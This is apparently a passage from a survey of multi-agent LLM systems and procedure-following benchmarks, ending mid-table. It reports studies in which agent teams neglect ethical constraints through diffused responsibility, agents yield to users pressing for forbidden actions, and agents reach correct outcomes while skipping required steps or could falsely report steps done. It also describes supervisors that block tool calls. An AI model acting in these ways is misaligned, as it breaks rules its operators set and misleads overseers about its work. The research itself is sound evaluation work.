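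In the paper's appendix, Hong and colleagues report running GPT-4 on HumanEval themselves, five times in each of several settings. GPT-4 averaged 72.4% when prompted with only the problem, and 81.2% when a short script extracted the code from its replies. MetaGPT without executable feedback scored 81.7%, which is about one more problem out of 164. Compared with the fairer 81.2% baseline, almost all of MetaGPT's gain came from running the code. HumanEval is a poor test of a company's procedures, though, because each problem requires only a single function, which leaves an architect little to design.

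The researchers therefore wrote 70 larger tasks, such as building a snake game or a program for managing customer records, and compared the systems on seven of them. People graded how well each program ran, from 1 (non-functional) to 4 (flawless), and counted the corrections it needed, each typically up to three lines long.

| Average over seven tasks | ChatDev | MetaGPT without executable feedback | MetaGPT |
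|---|---|---|---|
| Executability (1 to 4) | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Human corrections | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |
| Tokens (units of text) used | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Running time in seconds | 762 | 503 | 541 |

MetaGPT had nearly all of its lead in executability before it ran any code, but executable feedback accounts for about 85% of the reduction in human corrections. The comparison with ChatDev can't isolate the effect of the written procedure, because the two systems also have different prompts and ways of communicating. AutoGPT got the lowest grade on all seven tasks.

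Seven tasks is a small sample, and it seems to have been a favourable one. MetaGPT without executable feedback averaged 3.67 for executability on those seven, but 3.36 across all 70 tasks. Scores also varied with the model used. On five tasks, with the same procedure, MetaGPT scored 3.8 with GPT-4, 2.8 with GPT-3.5 and 1.4 with the open model DeepSeek Coder.

The most direct evidence for the roles comes from an experiment that removed them. An engineer working alone scored 1.0 for executability and needed ten corrections. Adding a product manager raised the score to 2.0, and adding an architect raised it to 2.5. With the project manager included, the team scored 4.0 and needed 2.5 corrections, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. The improvement is large for the added cost, but the experiment covered only two tasks. Each additional role also brought another document and more work by the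 model before coding began. Hong and colleagues did not test a single agent that wrote the same documents in the same order, so the results don't show whether the team helped or whether writing the documents would have been enough.

### ChatDev's chain of conversations

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fixes the order of the work but still has the agents converse. It divides a project into design, coding and testing. It then splits coding into writing and completing the code, and testing into a code review and a trial run, which makes five subtasks. The roles include a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester.

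In ChatDev, only two agents talk in each subtask. One gives instructions and the other proposes solutions. They stop when they agree, when two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. The next phase receives the agreed solution but not the conversation. Unlike MetaGPT, which prescribes a document for each role, ChatDev prescribes who talks to whom about what and leaves the pair to work out the answer.

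To reduce invented details, ChatDev uses its own method, which Qian and colleagues call communicative dehallucination. Before answering a vague instruction, the assistant asks for specifics, such as the exact name of a software library the program needs. The assistant changes the code only after the instructor replies.

Qian and colleagues tested the system with GPT-3.5 on tasks from a collection of 1,200 software descriptions. They calculated a quality score by multiplying three measures: the share of programs without placeholder code, the share that ran, and the similarity between the programs and their descriptions. The full system scored 0.395. Stopping after the first draft of the code reduced the score to 0.251, and removing the requests for specifics reduced it to 0.309.

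Removing the role descriptions from the prompts reduced performance the most. Quality fell to 0.221, and the share of programs that ran dropped from 88% to 58%, even though the phases and paired conversations remained. This doesn't show that the work needs to be divided among several agents, because the role descriptions also contained useful instructions that a single agent could follow. One told the programmer to prefer graphical interfaces, and without it the programmer wrote command-line programs. Another told the reviewer to look carefully for bugs.

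### Where agent teams fail

Average scores reveal little about why a team of agents fails. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons in traces, the complete records of agents' runs. The latest version of the study covers 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks.

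Experts first read 150 traces and built the categories from what they found. They refined the definitions until annotators working separately largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then labelled the full collection with these definitions. Its agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.77, but still good. The resulting taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups. The percentages are shares of all the failures recorded.

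| Group | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
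| Verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

An earlier version of the study called the first group "specification issues" and gave the three groups shares of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%. Those figures still appear in other work, such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Design and coordination problems make up about three quarters of the failures, but teamwork didn't necessarily cause them. The most common failure, repeating steps, also occurred in the single ReAct agents of 2022. Acting against one's own reasoning counts as a coordination problem, but an agent can do it alone. Measuring how many failures a team adds would require matching traces from single agents. The shares also depend on which systems were sampled. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that these teams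 shared an orchestrator and a workspace, and that some failure modes, such as step repetition, presuppose a shared process.

Agents disobeyed their role specification in only 1.5% of the recorded failures, so keeping agents in their roles was evidently not the main difficulty. Cemri and colleagues also compared MetaGPT and ChatDev on the same programming tasks with the same model. MetaGPT had far fewer design and coordination failures, as one would expect if its documents worked as intended, but it had more verification failures, possibly because ChatDev has separate phases for review and testing.

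The researchers then tried to fix ChatDev, which had originally succeeded 25.0% of the time on a set of small programming projects. They rewrote the role prompts, and one of the changes allowed only the senior agent in a pair to end a conversation. Success rose to 34.4%. In a second version, they changed the procedure so that work went back for revision until the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review, or until it reached a limit on the number of rounds. This version succeeded 40.6% of the time.

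Both changes helped. The change of procedure helped more, but only by two projects, as the scores correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32. Even with the better procedure, the agents failed on 19 projects.

### Who is responsible for the whole product

An agent can stay in its role and do its own task well while the team's product turns out badly. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams achieved business goals better than single agents but followed ethical guidelines less closely. They attributed the weaker adherence partly to agents reasoning about their own narrow tasks and overlooking constraints on the whole project.

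In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to close this gap. In one of their tasks, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient on average, even if the program treats nobody else. The agents therefore had to prioritize either safety or cost.

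In the basic team, a project manager divided the work into eight modules, and eight programmers each built one. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the model, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the program built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less for two other Claude models. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting views. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

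The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the basic team's safety score, averaged over the five models.

| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent in place of the team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

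The safety lead was a programmer who was responsible for the safety of the assembled program and could change any file. The project manager wrote the safety document, a specification for the whole system, before dividing up the work. Used alone, each helped in some settings but not reliably. Using both brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level with every model, and closed most of the gap on the recommender with every model except Opus 4.6.

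A shared group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Review was also unreliable, whether done by dedicated reviewers, fellow programmers or the project manager. Telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't make it reliable.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the assembled program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Differences in this behaviour statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but 16% on the recommender, where the effect was not statistically significant. Even the sepsis figure is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the team structures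 but not the behaviour.

The safety document seems to work differently. It did not lead agents to test more or notice more harm on the sepsis task, so the researchers infer that it made them more cautious in writing their own modules. This caution has a downside, and a higher safety score doesn't necessarily mean a better program, since a program that treats every patient gets a perfect score. The study uses the single agent's choice as its standard and covers only Claude models.

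On ten consulting tasks, the researchers gave one agent, outside the normal chain of command, authority over the ethics of the proposal. With Claude Opus 4.1, this alone raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's. That agent has a fixed role, as does the technology chief who must approve the work in the repaired ChatDev. Both improvements came from adding a responsibility that the original procedure had left out.

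### What a demonstration can establish

MetaGPT and ChatDev each beat the other in tests run by their own developers. Hong and colleagues rated MetaGPT 3.75 out of 4 for executability and ChatDev 2.25. Qian and colleagues found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's, and human judges preferred ChatDev's program in 88% of comparisons. The tests used different tasks and measures. Qian and colleagues also ran both systems on GPT-3.5, and MetaGPT had done worse with that model in Hong and colleagues' tests. Both results can be accurate, but they don't show whether documents or conversations make the better procedure.

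*MetaAgent* (2025) criticises both evaluations for relying mainly on subjective measures. It uses objective checkpoints for each program instead, and finds that its own automatically designed teams beat MetaGPT. Such a win is weak evidence even when the scoring is objective, because developers who compare their own system with a rival's know their own better and choose the tasks.

Later comparisons by other researchers are less favourable to the simulated company. *E2Edev* (2025) found that agent frameworks did not consistently improve on the plain model, and that teams often did worse than single agents. MetaGPT failed nearly all of the study's whole-project tests, even with strong models. The study attributes the poor results to breakdowns in communication between the agents, which the documents were meant to prevent. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric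 Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) compared seven systems, some of them teams and some single agents. The teams wrote more complete programs, but the single agents' programs ran more reliably and matched the requirements better.

MetaGPT and ChatDev showed that a language model following a fixed procedure could turn one sentence into a small working game, which was not obvious in 2023. Qian and colleagues judged such systems more suitable for prototypes than for complex real-world software. Removing parts of a system can also show which parts it depends on, at least for the model and tasks tested.

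To show that the procedure caused the gain, researchers would have to give a single agent the same model, tools and budget, let it run its code, and vary only whether it follows the prescribed steps. Neither paper did this. In November 2025, *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* still described systematic comparisons of agent designs as limited. The old results are even harder to apply to stronger models. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) notes that the benchmark results for these role-based systems come from models of the GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 class. A division of labour that helped those models may be unnecessary for one that can plan, write and test a program alone.

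## Benchmarks of how well models follow a written procedure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers can run on different models. In these benchmarks, a model receives a written procedure and a case to handle, usually with tools, and its work is scored automatically for correctness. Some benchmarks score the agent's steps as well as the outcome, while others score only the final answer.

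Two of the tests, SOPBench and SOP-Bench, have names that differ only by a hyphen. SOPBench comes from a university group and simulates customer service, while SOP-Bench comes from Amazon and covers procedures from a dozen industries. They have different tasks and scoring rules, so their scores can't be compared. Both came after FlowBench (2024), which compared procedures written as text, code and flowcharts. Shi and colleagues later used these formats for their ReAct agents.

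### Checking a run against a graph

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has 167 tools and more than 900 test cases across seven customer service domains, including banking, libraries and hotels. An earlier version, *AgentOrca*, had 663 cases in five domains and explains the method in detail.

Each case is about one main action, such as transferring money at the bank. The procedure allows a transfer only if five conditions hold: the sender has an account, the recipient has an account, the customer has logged in, the customer has given the account's administrator password, and the balance is larger than the transfer amount. The agent has a tool for checking each condition, and some of these tools have conditions of their own. The password check requires a login, and the balance lookup requires a login and an existing account.

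These rules form a graph. In a correct run, the agent looks up both accounts, logs the customer in, checks the password and the balance in either order, and then makes the transfer. An agent that checks the balance before logging the customer in breaks the procedure, even if the customer is entitled to the transfer.

Li and colleagues create more test cases by changing which conditions are met. For example, if a customer asks to send $100 but has only $50, the agent should refuse. GPT-4o writes a request and a small database to fit each combination of conditions, and the researchers run the case to confirm that the expected outcome is right.

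The rules are also written as program code, so runs can be scored automatically. The code first checks whether the agent took any action whose conditions were unmet. A second check compares the final database with the one the code would have produced. A third compares the agent's tool calls with the graph, because an agent could correctly guess that a transfer is allowed without checking. A run must pass all three checks.

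*FM SO.P* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the pass rates of 18 models in all seven domains. The table shows eight of the models and four of the domains, along with each model's overall rate across all seven domains.

| Model | Bank | Healthcare | Library | Hotel | All seven domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 76.5% | 93.1% | 43.6% | 56.1% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 77.1% | 83.1% | 55.1% | 62.2% | 67.7% |
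| GPT-4.1 | 71.9% | 80.0% | 61.5% | 42.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 73.9% | 65.4% | 39.8% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.6% | 55.4% | 57.7% | 51.0% | 62.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.3% | 72.3% | 37.2% | 24.0% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.7% | 28.5% | 38.5% | 14.3% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.9% | 17.7% | 21.8% | 1.0% | 11.3% |

The two highest-scoring models reason at length before answering, and Li and colleagues attribute such models' success to planning before they act. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with extended reasoning (53.3%) than without it. The best model overall was also mediocre on the library tasks, so an average score is a poor guide to how an agent would do in a particular business.

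In tests of the first version, the agents rarely called a tool incorrectly. Their most common error was carrying out the wrong sequence of steps, followed by misjudging whether the main action was allowed. Part of the difficulty was finding the relevant rules. When the researchers supplied only the tools a case needed and the rules for those tools, GPT-4o-mini's pass rate rose from 43.7% to 69.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 49.2% to 73.3%.

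Persuasion had a large effect in the opposite direction. On a set of healthcare tasks, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user who kept pressing for a forbidden action. The pass rate of the GPT-4o agent fell from 81.7% to 53.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's halved to 25.6%. All these models are old, and newer ones may resist better, but an agent that obeys the rules with a polite customer may break them when a customer insists.

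### Scoring only the final answer

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) has 2,411 tasks in 12 domains, from registering patients to classifying dangerous goods. The first version, from June 2025, had 1,811 tasks in 10 domains, and the public release that Schabert and Peters used has 2,163 tasks in 14 domains, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the version.

The agent gets the procedure, the details of one case and a set of mock tools that return precomputed answers. It must produce a structured result, such as a hazard class. The main measure, task success rate, is the share of tasks in which this result is correct. Nandi and colleagues record the tool calls but don't score them, so a high success rate is not evidence that the agent followed the procedure. Schabert and Peters could therefore find so many correct answers from runs that had skipped most of the procedure.

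The origin of the procedures is somewhat unclear. In 2026 Nandi and colleagues wrote that industry experts drafted them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refined them. In the 2025 version they called the benchmark synthetic and said the model generated the procedures from a short brief, after which experts checked them. The ten procedures in both versions have exactly the same lengths.

Results vary widely between procedures. The table gives the average result across all the models and agents tested, and the best single result, for seven of the 13 procedures (one domain has an easy and a hard version).

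| Procedure | Tools | Average success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral abuse, easy version | 3 | 94.3% | 98%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Email intent | 4 | 88.7% | 99%, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Patient intake | 6 | 88.1% | 100%, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Warehouse inspection | 12 | 43.5% | 69%, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Content flagging | 4 | 38.0% | 60%, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Aircraft inspection | 7 | 33.4% | 99%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
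| Video annotation | 26 | 27.8% | 58%, GPT-OSS-120B |

No model was best in every domain. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average of the 11 models run as ReAct agents, but the best result on video annotation. Results also depended on the agent loop. On aircraft inspection, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 97% of tasks as a ReAct agent and in 45% with a simpler loop that used the model's built-in tool calling.

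Nandi and colleagues emphasise that newer models did not always do better. Their main example is that Claude Opus 4 scored 72.4% and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 63.3%, both as ReAct agents. Opus is the larger model line, so the two models differ in size as well as age. The drop within each line was smaller, from 72.4% to 68.3% between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and from 68.7% to 63.3% between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. With built-in tool calling, the drop was 1.5 points for Opus and 0.3 for Sonnet. The researchers used one fixed configuration for all models and acknowledge that tuning it to each model could change the scores. The results support retesting an agent with a new model before switching to it, but they are weak evidence that the newer models are worse at following procedures.

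Extra tools clearly hurt performance. Only six of the 26 tools for video annotation are relevant. When Nandi and colleagues removed the 20 distractors, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 20.8% to 37%. This agrees with the SOPBench result and is one reason to expect that scaffolds would help by showing the model only the tools for the current step.

### Wide and deep procedures

SOP-Bench gives mixed evidence on whether branches make a procedure hard. Agents averaged 84% on the hard version of the referral abuse procedure, which has 12 decision points, but only 28% on video annotation, which has two. Video annotation is longer and has far more tools, so Nandi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about which feature makes a procedure hard.

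Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked at branching more directly in *SOP-Maze*. They work at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, and started from 300,000 logged requests that its departments had sent to language models. They turned the most common kinds of request into 397 tasks in 23 business scenarios, with prompts averaging about 5,000 tokens. The version published at ACL 2026 divides these tasks into 3,422 subtasks.

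The model has no tools. It reads a procedure and an input, usually a conversation, and gives an answer in a set format. In a customer-service task, for instance, it may have to give the number of the reply that the procedure prescribes at that point in the conversation. A program can then check the number without judging the wording.

The researchers sort procedures into two classes. Wide procedures have at most three levels but many options at each, and average 58 endpoints. Deep procedures require a long chain of decisions, each depending on the last. The strongest of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning turned on, scored 64 out of 100 on deep procedures and 32 on wide ones.

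These scores overstate accuracy because a wrong answer in the right format earns 20 points out of 100. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 46 overall but answered only 132 of the 397 tasks (33%) correctly. On one wide task, rating customer service, every model scored between 18 and 20, about what a model would get if all its answers were properly formatted but wrong.

Wang and colleagues examined the wrong answers of the top three models and found three kinds of error, which can occur together:

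- **Route blindness** means leaving the prescribed path. In wide procedures, models took the wrong branch. In deep ones, they skipped steps because they wrongly believed that the conditions for a later step were already met. They also missed exceptions, such as an instruction to prefer step 9 when steps 3 and 9 both apply.
- **Conversational fragility** means misunderstanding how people talk. One customer threatened to complain and then decided to let the matter go, but models still recorded a complaint. Another was driving, and models confused the navigation system's voice with the customer's answers.
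- **Calculation errors** are mistakes with times or arithmetic.

For DeepSeek-V3.1, the researchers counted 177 cases of route blindness, 166 of conversational fragility and 60 calculation errors. A stricter scaffold would help with route blindness but not with conversational fragility. A program that enforces the order of steps can prevent a skipped step, but it will take the wrong branch if the model misclassifies the customer as still complaining.

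The test doesn't show that width is harder than depth in general, because the wide and deep tasks involve different work. Wang and colleagues also chose inputs that had caused trouble for the company's staff when they used language models, so 33% is not an estimate of how often a model would succeed in ordinary use.

### Right outcomes reached the wrong way

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, scores the outcome and the process separately, so it can measure how often they diverge. It contains 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare. In one task, a customer disputes a bank transaction they did not authorise. If the bank requires written confirmation of the dispute, American rules oblige it to tell the customer so and give an address. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only one gave this notice, and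 checking the final records would not reveal which one did.

Across seven models, agents reached the right outcome in 582 of 840 runs but followed the process rules in only 116 of those. The researchers call the other 466, about 80% of the apparent successes, false passes. These are similar to the corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues found on τ-bench. Every model had false passes, and counting them changed the ranking of the models.

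The customer's confirmation cannot explain these failures. In the default setting, the agent only prepares a draft, and the surrounding software submits it after the customer confirms the details. The software guarantees this order, but it does not ensure that the agent gives a required notice or avoids a forbidden promise.

The 80% figure also reflects strict scoring, because one failed requirement fails the whole process. A language model judges the requirements that depend on wording, and the experts who reviewed the rules were software engineers. The researchers say that a false pass does not show that anyone broke the law.

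### Scores for newer models

There seem to be no published scores on SOPBench, SOP-Bench or SOP-Maze for the strongest models of late 2026. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of presenting and enforcing procedures, contains the newest SOPBench results, from July 2026. With the benchmark's own text in the prompt, Qwen3.7-Plus passed 85.6% of 125 bank cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 70.4%. The best score on the same cases in the benchmark's original tests was 82.4%, shared by GPT-4o and two other models.

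This is surprisingly little progress, but the comparison is rough because the newer tests used a different simulated user and allowed fewer turns. An agent could also pass most of the cases and still be of little use to customers with legitimate requests. The agent should refuse in 86 of the 125 cases, so a model that got every refusal right and failed every permitted request would score 69%.

The website Wizwand lists April 2026 SOP-Bench scores of 85% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the scaffold. These are far above the averages Nandi and colleagues reported, but the listing doesn't state how many tasks the model attempted. All five scores on the page are multiples of five, which would fit a sample as small as 20. The scores suggest that the published baselines are out of date, but they aren't reliable enough to serve as new baselines.

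### What the scores leave out

Mock tools are more dependable than real ones. Nandi and colleagues used stored answers to give every run the same conditions, which makes comparisons fair but removes the timeouts and outdated records that an agent meets at work. Real users are missing too. In the main tests of *AgentOrca*, the agent got a single request at the start and no further input. CXBench has a language model play the customer, and SOP-Maze uses realistic conversations that the model doesn't take part in. None of these setups shows how an agent would cope with a real person who reacts to what it says.

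The tests also treat the procedure as correct. In SOPBench, the code version of the rules defines the right answer, so an agent that noticed a harmful rule and asked a supervisor about it would fail the case. Wang and colleagues kept some of the untidy logic of Meituan's procedures, but they resolved contradictions with the staff concerned and accepted only tasks with a single correct answer. Real procedures don't always give a single correct answer, as the two conflicting versions of the hospital booking procedure showed. These benchmarks also don't measure how many real cases the rules cover.

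Some benchmark tasks are faulty. *Compile, Then Page* excluded nine bank cases that no model had passed in the original tests. These suspect cases made up almost a fifth of the 48 bank cases in which the agent should act. They involved three kinds of request, and the paper confirmed simulator defects for two of these kinds. Researchers who reused SOP-Bench found that its warehouse domain was also faulty, which may explain some of the low scores there.

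Even a sound task measures the scaffold along with the model. Qwen2.5-7B passed 5.2% of the bank tasks on SOPBench's official leaderboard, but 65.6% in the scaffold built for *Compile, Then Page*, with the same procedure text. Leaving out nine suspect cases can't explain a gap that large. The stronger model that the researchers ran in both setups scored about the same, 82.4% and 79.2%, so a weak model's low score may reflect the software around it more than its ability to follow a procedure.

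## The same procedure in the prompt or enforced from outside

Researchers can separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model by giving one model the same procedure in two ways: as text in its prompt, or through outside software that releases the steps, checks the tool calls or picks the branch. In two of three experiments from 2026 that made this comparison, the outside software improved compliance. In the third, it did worse than the prompt on nearly every measure, and the researchers concluded that strong models no longer need an orchestrator for conversations that follow a set procedure.

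### Releasing one step at a time

Schabert and Peters tested step-level delivery on SOP-Bench, Amazon's collection of industrial procedures. Schabert works at Amazon Web Services, which hosted the models.

In the prompt version, the model receives the whole SOP at the start and works through it with its tools. In the step-level version, the prompt contains only the SOP's name, a ban on improvising and an instruction to call a tool named run_sop. That call returns a single instruction, which in the refund example would be to identify the customer. The model calls the customer lookup, submits a structured record of what it did and found, and only then receives the next instruction, so it can't read ahead. The records form a log that a supervisor can check step by step.

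The server moves to the next step when the model reports the current one done, so a model could report a lookup it never made. Step-level delivery therefore gives a weaker guarantee than a precondition on a tool, which depends on the recorded call rather than the model's report.

The researchers ran 15,475 trials in 13 domains with four open-weight models. Ministral 3 8B is much smaller than the other three. The table covers the 12 domains where they could measure adherence, again defined as calling at least half of the tools a case needs. Each cell gives the result with the SOP in the prompt, then the result with step-level delivery.

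| Model | Adherence | Correct answers without the procedure, as a share of runs | Grounded success | Change in task success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 4.5% → 0.3% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 3.1% → 0.2% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 2.1% → 0.2% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 2.3% → 0.2% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 |

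Every model followed the procedure more often, and almost no correct answers still came from runs that had skipped most of it. Grounded success clearly rose only for the small model, by 6.5 points. Its task success rose by only 2.3 points, which could be chance, so about two thirds of the gain in grounded success came from replacing shortcuts with properly executed runs. Task success fell somewhat for all the larger models.

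The business-customer checks described earlier show where those losses can come from. Step-level delivery cut the share of correct answers reached by shortcut from 31–49% to 0–8%, but the models sometimes got the answer wrong when they didn't take the shortcut. DeepSeek V3.2 had been right in 73 of the 90 cases, 36 of them by shortcut, but was right in only 35 under step-level delivery. Kimi K2.5's total fell less, from 71 to 54, and its grounded correct answers rose from 37 to 54. A bank that must prove it checked every customer might accept either result, but it would have to plan for more wrong answers.

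The improvement in adherence also depends on the lenient threshold. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool instead of half of them, adherence under step-level delivery fell from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. They warn that the benchmark can't show which version follows the procedure more completely, because any list of required tools drawn from one version's successful runs makes the other version look worse. For the small model, the reduction in shortcuts held under every definition they tried.

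Runs also became more alike, although the change was clear only for DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5. On the dangerous goods procedure, GLM 5 went from six different sequences of tool calls to one. The small model followed the SOP more often, but in more varied ways.

### Where the steps branch

The effect varied widely between procedures. Grounded success rose by 39.8 points on detecting falsified web traffic, averaged over the four models, and by 13.3 on patient intake. Models had often abandoned these two procedures when the whole text was in the prompt. Grounded success fell by 21.6 points on video classification and by 14.0 on the hard version of the referral abuse procedure, both of which are decision trees. The small model's score also fell on referral abuse, from 60% to 38%.

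Schabert and Peters attribute the losses to the model's inability to look ahead. Their server provides the steps but doesn't use tool results to select a branch, so the model has to decide whether the current instruction applies to its case without seeing the later alternatives. They suggest having the server choose the next step based on the tool results, but they did not test this.

Step-level delivery can be sensitive to the order of tests in a procedure. In pilot runs on the customer service decision tree, it scored 14 points lower than putting the whole SOP in the prompt. The step records showed that the errors came from two steps that sorted cases into "escalated" and "resolved". The model read the escalation condition first and stopped there, even when the case was already resolved. A model that sees the whole SOP can compensate for a badly ordered test. A separate agent read the records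 and put the "resolved" test first, in under a minute, and the gap shrank to 4 points.

That repair is a good argument for keeping step records, but it also gives the step-level version a slight advantage. The researchers corrected the SOPs using only the step-level logs, and they found the faults on the same tasks they later used for the evaluation. They gave the prompt version the corrected text but did not debug it separately.

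Step-level delivery cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as putting the SOP in the prompt, because the system resent the growing conversation at every step without caching it. For Kimi K2.5, the cost per run rose from $0.021 to $0.044 and the time from 37 to 81 seconds. The small model cost $0.010 per run with step-level delivery, and Schabert and Peters calculate that its grounded answers were about 3.5 times cheaper than Kimi K2.5's under the same delivery. But a company that cares only about grounded answers could leave the SOP in Kimi K2.5's prompt. On the paper's figures, Kimi K2.5 then gives a grounded answer in 85.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for the small model, at a cost of about $0.025 per grounded answer instead of $0.015.

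### The effect of precise wording

Before the main experiment, Schabert and Peters rewrote every SOP in a stricter form, using the keywords MUST, SHOULD and MAY as internet standards do. Both versions used the rewritten text. They measured the effect of the rewriting in a separate test with DeepSeek V3.2.

| DeepSeek V3.2, 12 domains | Task success | Grounded success |
|---|---|---|
| Original SOP in the prompt | 60.8% | 60.6% |
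| Rewritten SOP in the prompt | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Rewritten SOP, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% |

Rewriting the procedure raised grounded success by nearly 18 points, while changing how it was delivered made almost no difference. In early trials, adding the keywords alone had achieved very little. The useful changes were naming the exact tool and inputs for each step, stating the thresholds for decisions, and saying what to do in unusual cases. The more precise text also sometimes let the model work out the answer from the rules without calling the tools. These shortcuts rose from 0.3% to 5.1% of correct answers.

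The researchers never delivered the original SOPs step by step, so it is unknown whether step-level delivery would have helped more with a vague text. Timing was also not the only difference, because the step-level version included extra advice, such as treating an empty tool result as a success, that they could have given to the prompted agent too.

The warehouse domain, which they excluded as faulty, shows how following a procedure can lead to wrong answers. A bug made the barcode tool report a match based on whether the order number was even. This contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that trusted the tool could score at most 58.7%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 57% with the SOP in its prompt and 45% with step-level delivery. The prompted agent had ignored the tool and read the value from the case data. The step records exposed the bug because they showed an agent following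 the SOP and still failing. But in a real warehouse, the agent with step-level delivery would have repeated the tool's mistake until somebody read those records.

### Contracts that block a tool call

Outside software can also check each tool call before it runs while leaving the agent free to choose its steps. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes one such supervisor, ContrAgent. Xiao and Nuzzo work at the University of California, Berkeley. Xiao also works at the company Sponsio Labs, as does Liu, and both have a stake in the result because ContrAgent's code grew out of the company's enforcement software and Sponsio's product page advertises "unbreakable" contracts.

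A contract is a rule about a sequence of actions. In the paper's example, an agent needs approval before it pays a refund, and no refund may exceed $42. In the temporal logic introduced earlier, one can write this as

(¬refund **U** approval) ∧ **G**(refund → amount ≤ 42)

Here **U** means "until" and **G** means "always". Unlike the weak until in the hospital rule, this **U** also requires the approval to happen at some point.

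ContrAgent checks each action without using a language model. It treats the formula as an automaton, a simple machine that reads the run one action at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. In the initial state, no approval has occurred. If the model proposes a refund in this state, no later action could repair the violation, so ContrAgent rejects the call before the refund tool runs, leaves it out of the record and tells the model which step is missing. Approval moves the automaton to a second state, in which ContrAgent allows a refund of $40 but still rejects one of $50 because of the amount.

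A rule that a confirmation must follow every refund works differently, because the agent could still send the confirmation later. ContrAgent keeps such a rule open during the run, reminds the agent of it at the end and records a violation if the confirmation never comes. Contracts can also specify what the surrounding systems must supply, such as valid authorisation data, so that a report can separate the agent's errors from errors in those systems.

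Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, whose customer service rules already exist as graphs of conditions. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash three times on 40 tasks in each of the seven domains. In the table, success is the share of permitted requests that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden requests that it did not carry out.

| Version | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
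|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
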